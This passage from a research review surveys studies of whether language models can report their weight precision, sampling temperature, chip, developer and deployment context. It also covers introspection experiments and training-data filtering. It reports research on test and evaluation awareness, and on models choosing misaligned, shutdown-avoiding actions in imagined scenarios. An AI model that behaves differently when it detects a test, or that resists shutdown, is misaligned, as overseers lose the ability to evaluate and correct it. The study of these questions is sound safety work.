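| Same, largest variability | One chip | at least 99.9% | 67.9% |
| Same, largest variability | Many simulated chips | – | 93.7% |

Sharpness-aware training penalizes settings at which a small change would greatly increase the loss. It also helped on a real optical chip when the temperature changed. When Xu and colleagues trained the chip's settings in software by the usual method, accuracy was 80% at 22 °C but fell as low as 7% as they varied the temperature between 21 and 23 °C. With sharpness-aware training, accuracy was 97% at 22 °C and stayed high across the range.

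A network can depend on its chip without any visible loss of accuracy. Bashir and colleagues trained a network on many simulated optical chips to sort banknotes into two classes. At three-quarters of the largest variability, it was still right 98.1% of the time on new chips, although the optical transformation had a fidelity of only 58.7% to the intended one. Most banknotes were far enough from the boundary between the classes that the changes in the transformation didn't affect their label.

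### What the trained settings contain

Training with the hardware in the loop produces clear cases of adaptation, and it also puts information about the training device into the settings. Anyone who knows that the weight in the example should have been 1, and sees that it is 0.91, can work out that the device had a gain of 1.1. *Optimizing Physical Neural Networks through Device Variable Selection* (2026) reports that training tended to assign signals to different electrodes on two physical devices.

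*Metadevices that compute* (2026), a review, suggests that manufacturing disorder, noise and drift should become part of "the learned physical model". But the weight of 0.91 fits only the old device and stays the same when someone copies it to the device with a gain of 0.9, so the network can't use it to identify the device it is on now. None of these experiments shows a network that detects its device and adjusts to it.

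A network trained on a single device doesn't need to develop that ability, because fixed settings can compensate for flaws that never change. Thompson proposed testing each candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Bashir and colleagues simulated new chips at every training step and looked for one group of settings that worked for all of them.

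Even training on many chips doesn't have to produce a network that recognises its own chip. The network can cope with variation by detecting the differences and correcting for them, or by becoming less sensitive to them. Bashir and colleagues found that it became less sensitive. In a task where the network had to reproduce a given mathematical operation, at moderate variability, training on many chips made it 29% less sensitive to manufacturing differences than sharpness-aware training did. In their theory, the expected loss with fixed settings is roughly the error on a perfect chip plus a term that grows with this sensitivity, so the optimisation favours less sensitive settings.

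## Whether language models can report their own precision and sampling settings

Researchers have studied weight precision more carefully than any other fact a language model might report about its serving stack. It is a favourable test case because quantization disturbs a network far more than a change of chip does, and the experimenter always knows the true answer. Every version of the model can also receive the same prompt, so the text contains no clue to the precision. If models can't report their precision under these conditions, it would be surprising if they could report their chip.

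### Asking models about their weights

Izawa and colleagues named their study after anosognosia, a neurological condition in which patients don't recognise their own impairment. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, four open models whose names end with their parameter counts in billions. They tested each one in its original 16-bit form and in 8-bit and 4-bit versions.

They made these versions with three methods. Round-to-nearest moves each weight to the closest allowed value. GPTQ and AWQ first run the model on sample text to find a way of rounding that harms its performance less. All three methods divide the weights into groups, and the weights in each group share a scale. Each group usually had 128 weights, but some GPTQ versions used groups of 64 or 256.

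The researchers asked each version whether anything had modified it internally, whether its weights were quantized, and whether they were 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit. Because wording and the order of the options can affect a model's answer, they combined ten introductions, four instructions and six answer formats into 240 prompt templates for each question. For the two yes-or-no questions, the introduction told the model that both answers were equally likely. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

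The 8-bit versions gave much the same answers as the 16-bit originals. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported more often that it was quantized, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed their answers. Results also differed greatly between quantization methods, with error margins of almost 20%, so there was no consistent trend. Izawa and colleagues think the shifts at 4 bits probably come from damage to the models' general performance and aren't evidence that the models could detect that they were quantized.

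Quantizing to 8 bits often left no damage for a model to recognise. At that precision, GPTQ changed the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most 0.2 points. Rounding to nearest at 4 bits lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 43 points, from 69, but its answers about quantization, averaged over the methods, stayed about the same. A model that damaged may not answer any question reliably, so this result is weak evidence about whether it could detect the damage.

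Some patients with anosognosia become aware of their impairment when they watch a video of themselves. To test something similar, the researchers had each model answer an ordinary question before asking about its weights, so that it could examine its own text. This produced no consistent improvement.

### Where the signal is

A model could fail to report its precision or sampling settings because it receives no signal about them or because it doesn't use the signal it receives. Izawa and colleagues used probes to find out which.

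To test whether a model's text reveals its precision, they had the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each model answer 3,000 questions. They then had the 16-bit version read all the answers, and trained a probe on its activations to identify which version had written each one. The probe was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. For Gemma, it recognised 47.6% of the 4-bit answers, 36.7% of the 16-bit ones and 29.8% of the 8-bit ones. A single answer therefore contains almost no evidence of precision. Outside analysts can identify even the GPU a model runs on from its text, but they use around a hundred chosen prompts and already know how each candidate system answers them.

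By contrast, a probe on the model's activations as it read identical prompts was nearly 100% accurate from the first quantized layer through the middle layers (see the opening section). Its accuracy then fell but was still above 80% in the last third of the network, so the signal was still present in the layers that produce the answer.

The probe did as well with only the direction of each activation vector as it did with the full vector. With only the vector's length, its accuracy peaked at about 60%. The probe was therefore detecting more than quantization making activations larger or smaller overall.

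### Learning to recognise quantized text

Next, in one experiment, the researchers trained the 16-bit version of each model to judge text that the three versions had written. They left out questions to which all three gave the same answer. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models.

| Task | Chance | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the precision behind one text | 33% | 33–35% | 35–39% |
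| Pick which of two texts came from a given precision | 50% | 49–50% | 58–64% |
| Pick which of three texts came from a given precision | 33% | 34–38% | 61–63% |

Nearly all the improvement came from recognising 4-bit text. When the models saw all three texts, they picked out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time but were right about the other two less than half the time. A reader who always recognised the 4-bit text and guessed between the others would score 67% on this task, so the trained models probably learned little else.

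Comparison probably helps because all three texts answer the same question, so its difficulty affects them equally. A single clumsy answer might come from a damaged model or just from a hard question. A deployed model normally has only its own answer, and training barely helped in that condition.

### Learning to read the internal signal

The other experiment used the activations. Izawa and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers add to a model while leaving its original weights fixed. They attached one adapter to the 16-bit version and to the 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ versions, and trained it to answer questions such as "What is your weight bit-width?" correctly for each. For a label of one token, the loss is

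L(θ) = −average over x and p of log π(y_p | x; W_p, θ).

Here x is the prompt, p is the precision, W_p is the fixed weights at that precision, θ is the adapter, and π is the probability the model gives the correct label y_p. The prompt and the adapter are the same for all three versions, and only W_p differs. If the adapter ignored the effects of that difference, it could do no better than give each label a probability of 1/3, for a loss of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. To get a lower loss, it has to use the differences in activations that W_p causes.

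In the training data, the question, in one of 60 phrasings, followed one of 30,000 ordinary exchanges. The 16-bit version had written all the replies in these exchanges, so the text contained no trace of the other two versions. All four models were more than 90% accurate on 20 unseen phrasings within 600 training steps, and 100% accurate by the end of training.

As a control, the researchers attached an adapter to three identical copies of a 16-bit model and labelled them 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit. They ran this control on two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy never rose above chance. This is convincing evidence that the real adapter relied on internal differences. The study is also the clearest published case of a language model using its own activations to report a fact about its serving stack.

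However, the trained models didn't seem to connect this fact with others. They became better at the original bit-width questions, and Qwen3-8B exceeded 80%. But when the researchers asked whether the model had been modified or quantized, "yes" answers became more common for the 16-bit version too. Anyone who understood the answer "4-bit" here would also know that the weights were quantized.

### Why the adapter fails on new methods

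Izawa and colleagues then attached the same adapter to model versions it hadn't been trained on. With 8-bit weights from AWQ or round-to-nearest, the models always output "16-bit". Accuracy dropped steeply even when they kept GPTQ and changed the group size from 128 to 64 or 256. Training an adapter on both GPTQ and AWQ didn't solve the problem.

The activations distinguish the three versions, but the adapter needed training labels to name them. It learned that one pattern goes with "8-bit" without learning what 8-bit models have in common. When an unfamiliar quantization method produces a pattern that had no label, the adapter still gives one of the names it knows. An operator who changed quantization methods without retraining the adapter would get answers that sounded the same as before but might be wrong.

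Izawa and colleagues conclude that each quantization method leaves its own trace and that no trace is common to all of them. This goes further than the experiment supports. An adapter that sees only one or two methods can reach a perfect score by memorising their patterns, so training doesn't reward it for finding a shared feature even if one exists. Training on many methods and testing on one left out would be a better test for such a feature. The team instead suggests having the model memorise the pattern of its unquantized state and report departures from it. Such a model might notice an unfamiliar method, but it would still need labels or some other knowledge to name it.

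An earlier study, *Building Self-Awareness of LLMs Over Weight Quantization* (Poon and Xu, 2025), reported more promising results. Poon and Xu asked Qwen, Mistral, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 models about their quantization after showing them examples in the prompt. Izawa and colleagues object that these examples leaked the labels, and that Poon and Xu didn't compare their results with guessing. Using identical prompts for all versions avoids the first problem, which makes the newer negative result more credible.

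The study was limited to models with at most 32 billion parameters, and it didn't let them reason before answering. Reasoning might help a model connect "4-bit" with "quantized", but it couldn't help the model find the signal unless some part of the network already passed the signal on to the text.

### Guessing the temperature

A model can learn about its sampling temperature only from the tokens that the software picks. The software applies the temperature after the forward pass has computed the logits, so the temperature does not affect the activations that produced those logits.

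Comșa and Shanahan tried a series of prompts on Gemini Pro 1.0. When they asked it to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually answered that it didn't have one, and sometimes confused the term with body temperature. They then told it that it was a language model and had this setting. It then answered correctly in their low-temperature example, but at a high temperature it wrote a rambling reply with no estimate.

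Comșa and Shanahan had more success when they asked Gemini to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge its temperature from that sentence. At a temperature of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 2, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered "HIGH". They chose these examples to illustrate a concept and didn't measure how often such answers are right.

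Song and colleagues measured this with two GPT models and two newer Gemini models. They asked for sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at 21 temperatures. Each prompt asked for a factual sentence, asked for a crazy one, or didn't specify a style. The models' judgements of their own temperature followed the style instruction, and were nearly always "HIGH" for crazy sentences and "LOW" for factual ones.

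They then took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and had every model judge all of them. The models were no more accurate than random guessing, whether a model was judging a sentence it had just written, one of its own that the researchers presented as a language model's output, or one from another model.

The low accuracy is partly due to the prompts. A model that always answers "HIGH" for crazy sentences and "LOW" for factual ones will be right about half the time on these prompts, however well it can judge ordinary sentences. So the experiment shows that a change of style easily overrides the effect of temperature. It is weaker evidence about whether models can judge the temperature of text when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular style.

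A model could in principle estimate the temperature used to sample its own text better than a different model could. At a high temperature, the software often picks tokens to which the model gave a low probability. The model computed those probabilities, so it might estimate the temperature by comparing them with the tokens the software picked. A different model could only approximate those probabilities. The four models' results give no sign that the models made this comparison.

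### What should count as self-access

Comșa and Shanahan agree with Song and colleagues that the temperature affects the style of the text, and that the model infers the temperature from that style. The two groups disagree about whether this is introspection.

Comșa and Shanahan consider the causal link enough to make it a minimal case of introspection. They draw on philosophers who think that people learn about their own minds in much the same way as they learn about other people's. Their definition still excludes many self-reports. When they asked Gemini how it had written a poem, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. They attribute this claim to imitation of human writers, since nothing in the model's computation corresponds to reading aloud.

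Song and colleagues want a definition that explains why introspection would be useful. If a model could report internal facts that outsiders can't easily obtain, its reports would help people judge its honesty or reliability. A guess based on the text adds nothing, because an outside evaluator could make the same guess. They therefore require the model to outdo a third party, a condition they call privileged self-access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains the same idea with hunger, which you can feel in yourself in a way that others can't.

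The stricter definition, which requires privileged access, suits someone who wants to use a model's reports as evidence about its hardware. It is too narrow for someone who worries that a model might behave differently on test servers, because a model that can work out from its own text that it is on a test server can act on that conclusion, even if an outsider could have reached it too.

The shared adapter is harder to classify than the temperature guesses. The model with the adapter seems to have privileged access compared with a customer who sees only one answer, because it always names the precision correctly for the versions it knows, while the customer can't do much better than chance. But someone who could read the activations could train a probe to do the same job with little compute, so the classification depends on what the third party is allowed to see. Song and colleagues also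 suggest that the definition could exclude internal states that are too "low level", such as the value of one neuron, and this might rule out a pattern of rounding errors.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection requires a model to have representations about its own representations, as well as privileged access. A language model uses its activations in every computation, including judging that a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They compare a model that meets their requirement to a program that can obtain a description of the values in its memory as well as use them. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could be very accurate without meeting this requirement.

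The adapter may be a rule of this kind, connecting certain patterns with certain words. Its failure to connect "4-bit" with "quantized" suggests that the answer doesn't draw on a more general representation of the model's state. Accuracy alone couldn't settle whether it does, and Singh and colleagues think researchers will also need evidence about the model's internal organisation.

Singh and colleagues also found that several apparent cases of introspection don't require access to the activations. In one earlier experiment, researchers labelled sentences according to the activations they produced in a model, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. Models did well, but so did simple classifiers that saw only the input embeddings, which the model looks up for each token before its layers process them. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the meaning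 of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common label. The quantization experiments avoid this problem because every version of the model gets the same prompts, so differences between the versions can't come from the input.

### Disturbances that models can report

Researchers have had more success with larger, artificial changes to a model's activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used a method called concept injection on Anthropic's Claude models. He recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about {word}" and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector representing the word. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to its activations while it answered.

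A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, identified the concept correctly, and reported an injected thought before writing the word for it. The last requirement rules out cases where the model only notices an odd word in its own text. The temperature guesses would fail this requirement because they depend entirely on text the model has already written.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials across 50 words, at the best layer and injection strength. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. If the injection was too weak, the model didn't report it, and if it was too strong, the model wrote about the concept uncontrollably or produced garbled text. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model replied that it detected no injected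 thought and that the ocean remained calm.

A rounding error doesn't represent any concept, so random disturbances resemble it more closely than concept vectors do. Lindsey found that random vectors had to be stronger than concept vectors before Opus 4.1 reported anything. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) describes a test of open models with dropout, which sets some activations to zero, and with noise added to the activations. Rubin and colleagues mixed concept vectors with random ones when they tested whether a model could find the altered sentence among nine. The table compares the results, though the studies measured success differently.

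| Disturbance | Model | What the model reported |
|---|---|---|
| Concept vector (Lindsey) | Claude Opus 4.1 | Detected and named it in about 20% of trials |
| Strong random vector (Lindsey) | Claude Opus 4.1 | Detected an injection in 9 of 100 trials |
| Strongest noise (*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*) | Most of the open models tested | "Yes" at least 95.9% of the time, compared with at most 12.6% without any disturbance |
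| Weakest noise or dropout (same) | All the open models tested | "Yes" at most 16.2% of the time |
| Vector four times the typical size, in the first layer (Rubin and colleagues) | OLMo 3 32B | Found the right sentence 89.6% of the time (chance 11.1%) |
| Same, six layers later | OLMo 3 32B | Found the right sentence 37.7% of the time |

Models can evidently report a meaningless disturbance if it is large enough, but their accuracy also depends on the layer where it enters. OLMo's accuracy fell by more than half when the same relative disturbance entered six layers later. The wording of the prompt can make a large difference too. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a document with relevant information about introspection lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9% but raised that of a Qwen model. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual,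 without explaining injections, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had recognised one.

It is also unclear what the models detect. In Lindsey's experiment, each injection also put the model in an unusual state, so a correct "yes" could refer to the injection or just to the unusual state. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which only the text of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when the instructions told them to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. This suggests a general ability to detect that something is odd. A model with that ability might notice the effects of bad quantization, but it could confuse them with the effects of an odd prompt.

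*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) supports a similar interpretation. In its extensive replication on open models, detection was largely independent of which concept the researchers had injected. The results depended heavily on the prompt, but some evidence of detection remained after controlling for this. As with quantization, a model may be able to detect that something has changed without being able to identify the change.

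Training helps models both detect injected concepts and name them. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), another team used a LoRA adapter to train models to detect injections. On concepts outside the training data, the best results were 95.5% for detection and 71.2% for naming the concept, with no false alarms. An adapter for concept injection can therefore generalise, unlike the adapter for quantization.

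A likely reason is that researchers make a concept vector from the activations that a word produces in the model, and pretraining has already taught the model to write that word when those activations occur. The adapter mainly has to teach the model to report something it can already express. Nothing in pretraining connects the pattern of an 8-bit AWQ model with the word "8-bit", so an adapter has to learn each such connection from labels.

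### From precision to the chip

Models also have no word for a chip's rounding pattern, and rounding disturbs their activations much less than the vectors that Rubin and colleagues added. Those vectors were four times as long as a typical activation, whereas rounding a number once to the 16-bit format BF16 changes it by at most about 0.4%. Rounding differences can grow as they pass through the layers, but on this evidence we shouldn't expect a model to report them without being trained to. In the noise experiments, the models answered "yes" to the weakest disturbances hardly more often than when there was no disturbance.

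A trained adapter might do better, since the logits of a known model contained enough information for Zhang and colleagues to identify some GPUs. Researchers could train an adapter on two such chips, with the same weights and prompts, to see whether it can read that information from inside the model. For the chip itself, this is a possible answer to the question in *Architectural Introspection, Hardware Introspection*, "How would it even do that?" Nobody seems to have published the adapter experiment, or any test in which researchers moved a model to a different type of chip and checked whether its answer changed to match.

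## What models learn about themselves from training text

A model that can't detect the chip it runs on may still be able to guess it from training text. A model can learn from papers, press releases and forum posts about AI companies which companies make language models, which chips they use, when they released earlier models and what people use chatbots for. This gives it a prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before it has any evidence about its own case. To use the prior, the model must treat itself as one of the systems the text describes.

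Its guess about the chip then depends on its guess about the developer:

P(chip) = Σ P(developer) × P(chip | developer),

where the sum runs over every developer the model considers possible. Suppose a model gives a probability of 70% to company A, which uses only GPUs, and 30% to company B, which runs half its servers on GPUs and half on TPUs. It should then give GPUs a probability of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%. If company B really made it, the right figure is 50%. A mistake about the developer therefore becomes a mistake about the chip.

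Berglund and colleagues pointed out that training with human feedback, unlike pretraining, rewards a model for accurate statements about itself. They also thought pretraining alone might eventually teach a model what kind of system it is, because knowing this would make its picture of the world more precise, even if it didn't help predict the next word. The loss identity gives reason to expect this only if the knowledge improves some prediction, which they also considered possible.

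### Acting on a description

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model would act on a description it had seen only in training. They invented seven chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German, and Aardvark, which replies with a country's international calling code. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of the chatbots and then asked the models how one of the chatbots would answer a question. The prompt didn't mention the chatbot's task, and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

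The researchers first trained the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 identical copies of each description. Its average accuracy was at most 6%, compared with 2% before training, and they attributed the difference to noise in their automatic scoring. They then replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. Adding worked examples from three other chatbots raised accuracy further, but the examples had no effect without paraphrases.

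Paraphrases may help partly because they vary the order of the facts. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on a sentence of the form "a is b" did not become more likely to complete "b is" with "a". So a model could be trained on text saying that a company's chatbot runs on TPUs and still fail to name that chatbot when asked what runs on TPUs.

In both the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families, larger models were better at doing what a chatbot's description said. Size mattered less for recall, and even the smallest models learned to repeat the description in response to a new prompt. A model might similarly recite its developer's choice of chip without using that fact elsewhere.

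Accuracy fell when the prompt named only the company behind a chatbot, because the model then had to combine two training documents. The best score was 9%, though GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time with one version of the prompt. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, found a similar weakness in small transformers that had seen only fragments of longer chains of facts. They could calculate each value from the ones before it, but almost never produced a whole chain unless the prompt contained a worked example showing the order of the steps. A model would have to connect facts in the same way to guess its chip from its developer.

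Real training text also contains outdated and mistaken claims about AI systems. In another of the 2023 experiments, two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots, and further documents showed which outlet was right about 40 of them. The researchers asked GPT-3 about the other 20. When one outlet had been right 75% of the time, the model gave that outlet's answer 92% of the time. So a model can learn which sources are more reliable from how well they agree with the rest of its training data.

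GPT-3 is many generations old, so its low scores are weak evidence about current models. A more lasting limitation is that the prompts always indicated whose answer to give. The experiments therefore tested whether a model can act on a description of a chatbot, but not whether it can work out that a description applies to itself.

### Facts that no training document states

A model can also learn a fact that none of its training documents contains. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places identified only by codes such as "City 50337". The five places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers added noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single document identified any of the five.

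When asked which city a name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time. In multiple-choice questions about local food, where the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. The fine-tuning data never mentioned food, so the model must have combined the inferred location with what it already knew.

In another task, each training document recorded a single flip of a biased coin, and the model had to tell whether the chance of heads was 70% or 80%. Distinguishing the two with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' answers were not very accurate, but models trained on the 80% coin consistently gave more probability to 80% than models trained on the 70% coin did. These probabilities were enough to identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models, which shows that training had combined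 weak evidence from many documents in the models' weights.

The models could define simple functions such as x + 14 after seeing only inputs and outputs, but struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. In another harder version, each document used one of two functions without naming it. The models identified the pair more often than a baseline but still did poorly. This version is perhaps closest to a model's own situation, because text about its hardware may have no label connecting it to the model.

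GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. They still thought it unlikely that models of that time would show this ability where it mattered for safety, since the hidden facts would be much more complex. More recent work applies the idea to a model's own behaviour. As *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* notes, Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can describe their own tendencies, such as making risky decisions or writing insecure code, without explicit training to describe them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* cautions that such descriptions may be learned response templates.

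If a model can locate a city from its distances to other places, it might also be able to infer which chips a company uses from job adverts, prices and outage reports. No one seems to have tested this.

### The Situational Awareness Dataset

In 2024 Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which asks models about themselves. It has over 13,000 questions in seven task categories, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes the questions. Some ask for facts about the model, such as its training data and where it is deployed. Others ask it to recognise text it wrote, or to follow an instruction that requires knowing something about itself. Others ask whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces one of these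 prompts, an ordinary request for a lecture about the Critical Path Method, a technique for planning projects.

A model could answer many of the factual questions from its training text, but recognising its own writing requires some idea of how it writes. A single total score would hide this difference. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* also notes that scores on the dataset correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and questions whether the dataset measures situational awareness in particular. The correlation makes sense if models answer mainly from what they have read, because a model that has learned more from its training text should do better on both. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model can detect anything about its present circumstances.

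Newer results don't settle the matter. The same review cites a 2025 study by Phuong and colleagues in which models failed tests of situational awareness, and it considers the study's methods strong. *AwarenessBench* (2026) divides self-awareness into four functions. In the test for one of them, a model answers a question and then says, in a separate turn, whether it was able to answer correctly. This tests the model's knowledge of its own abilities, which it could have without knowing who runs it or on what machine.

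### Why models name the wrong developer

Most text about a model appears after its release, when its developer has already collected the training data. The pretraining data therefore contains a great deal about older systems and almost nothing about the model itself. If the model infers its identity from this data, the best-known assistants of a year or two earlier will seem the most likely answers.

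In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models which of them had written a passage. In its reasoning, GPT-5 rejected the option "gpt-5" because that model "isn't released yet". A person whose information ended when GPT-5's training data did could reasonably have made the same inference.

Dates produce a similar error. A model that guesses the current date from the newest events in its training text will always guess too early. It could correct for this if it knew how long companies usually take to release a model and when its own training data ends. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, cite earlier work showing that the cutoff dates developers report can differ from the effective ones.

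When Bai and colleagues asked "Who are you?", nine of the ten models named the right family every time. The exception, Z.ai's GLM-4.5, called itself Claude in half of its answers. Less direct questions produce more errors. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid the question inside stories, puzzles and pictures, and followed up as many as three times if a model avoided answering. Of 16 recent models, MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations and Qwen3.5-Plus in 74%, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models claimed to come from another developer. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, with some naming more than one.

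Another possible explanation, besides a wrong prior, is distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Developers often do this, and if those outputs include "I am Claude", the new model may learn that sentence too. Krishna and Jain suspect that this happens, but their experiment can't separate the two causes. A popular assistant appears often in web text and is also an attractive model to copy, so models would name the same few companies under either explanation.

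Developers can evidently correct the error. The rate of false claims fell from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus, and from 61% to 11% between two versions of Kimi. Krishna and Jain suggest that the newer versions had more training on their identity, though they haven't confirmed this. If so, a correct answer to "Who made you?" usually shows that the developer taught the model what to say.

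A model sometimes learns its identity from its prompt. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) compares models on their public websites with the same models queried through an API, the interface programmers use. Through the API, a version of GPT-4o became confused about its identity, particularly when the researchers asked which version of Claude it was, and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed similar confusion. On the websites, the models' instructions appeared to include wording much like the prompts the researchers had used to tell a model who it was.

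A model that knows its name may still not recognise its own writing. When Bai and colleagues asked ten models which of them had written a passage, accuracy was between 10% and 11%, about the 10% expected from guessing. In the set of longer passages, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written only 40% of the passages. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. The team also analysed the reasoning traces of four models and found that they often associated good writing with a few leading model families. GPT-5 attributed the phrase "not merely" to Claude, although Gemini used it most.

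An outsider with records of many models' answers can identify a model much more reliably than the model can identify itself. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method that identifies which of 94 models is answering from forty one-word replies to requests such as "Name a color". The method compares the replies with answers collected earlier from every candidate, and it is right 92.5% of the time. A model can't identify itself this way from its training data, because nobody could have collected its answers before it existed.

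### What removing the text would achieve

If models learn about their circumstances from documents, a developer could try removing those documents. Berglund and colleagues tested this on a small scale. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions, then used reinforcement learning to train it to write film reviews. A review earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 extra points for being in German, a bonus the prompt never mentioned. After 500 training steps, the model trained on descriptions of Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time, and its average reward reached 9.2. A control model, trained on otherwise the same data without the Pangolin descriptions, never learned to earn the bonus and levelled off at 0.94.

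Removal worked here because nothing else in the data connected Pangolin with German. It would have been much harder in the experiment with the unknown cities, where no document identified City 50337 as Paris. A developer would have had to notice that thousands of individually harmless distances together revealed the city.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed text about AI from the pretraining data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the data, which they replaced by repeating other documents. They then told the model it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned and served the model's own interests, for example by helping it avoid shutdown. On their main set of questions, the filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on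 unfiltered data.

They also trained a model on unfiltered data plus invented documents about AI systems behaving well. These documents made up about 1% of the training text, and the model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time. Adding them was much more effective than filtering. On questions for which the team had written no matching documents, the rate was 6%, compared with 22% for the model trained on filtered data and 40% for the model trained on unfiltered data alone. The advantage persisted after later training as an assistant.

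This is good evidence that text about AI systems in general affects what a model does when a prompt identifies it as an AI. But the experiment measured choices in imagined situations, and it didn't test whether the filtered model knew less about its developer, its hardware or the date. The filter also left basic knowledge about AI in place, by design.

Models trained only on old books are a more extreme case. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, none of which can describe a language model. They had to remove library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes that later institutions had added to the scans, and they doubt that anyone can remove every trace. An earlier model trained on nineteenth-century London text still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". According to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, Talkie,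 a 13-billion-parameter model whose training text is meant to end by 1930, can identify Franklin D. Roosevelt as president from 1933, which its makers acknowledge is an error.

The post *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?* records a user asking Talkie that question. Talkie answered that it was a man born in Virginia in 1856 who had studied at Princeton. The question invited a human description, so this exchange doesn't show what Talkie would say if asked plainly what it is. Still, nearly every "I" in its training text refers to a person, and a model that infers its identity from such text has little evidence that it is a machine.

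Training a model to hold conversations can also bring the removed information back. Developers usually train on example answers written by people today or by other language models. Luo and colleagues found that filtering modern facts out of such answers was not enough, because the wording still reflects the present. They instead built every answer from the words of a source passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Commercial developers, by contrast, normally want their assistants to say that they are AIs and who made them.

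Telling a trained model to ignore what it knows is less effective than filtering its training text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that asking a modern model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably keep later knowledge out of its answers, especially when that knowledge relates only indirectly to the question.

Filtering training text can also make a model less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses removing text that predicts AI will be hard to control, in case models learn to act as the text predicts. It warns that this could reduce a model's general abilities and make it less useful for AI safety research, and suggests training a separate version, with stricter safeguards, for that research. Removing text about hardware would have a similar drawback, because a model that had never read about GPUs could not help people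 program them.

Filtering training text could remove published descriptions of how particular chips add numbers that might help a model identify the chip behind a rounding pattern. It wouldn't remove clues in the prompt or rounding differences in the computation.

### When a correct answer about hardware is a guess

A model can name its chip correctly from what it learned in training text, just as it can name its developer. If the developer uses only one kind of chip and the training text includes this fact, a model that knows who made it can name the chip correctly every time without detecting anything about its hardware. If the developer uses several kinds, the model can at best name the most common one this way.

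Such guesses also go out of date. If the company switches to a new chip after collecting the training data, the training text would give the model no reason to doubt the old answer except the general knowledge that companies sometimes change suppliers.

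## What models infer about their deployment from prompts and tools

Developers collect a model's training data before deployment, so the model can't learn from it whether the current conversation is a test, who set it up or what day it is. The model has to infer these from the text of the conversation, or from tool results if it has tools. Researchers have studied test recognition most closely, because a model that recognises a test might behave differently during it.

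### Recognising a test from a transcript

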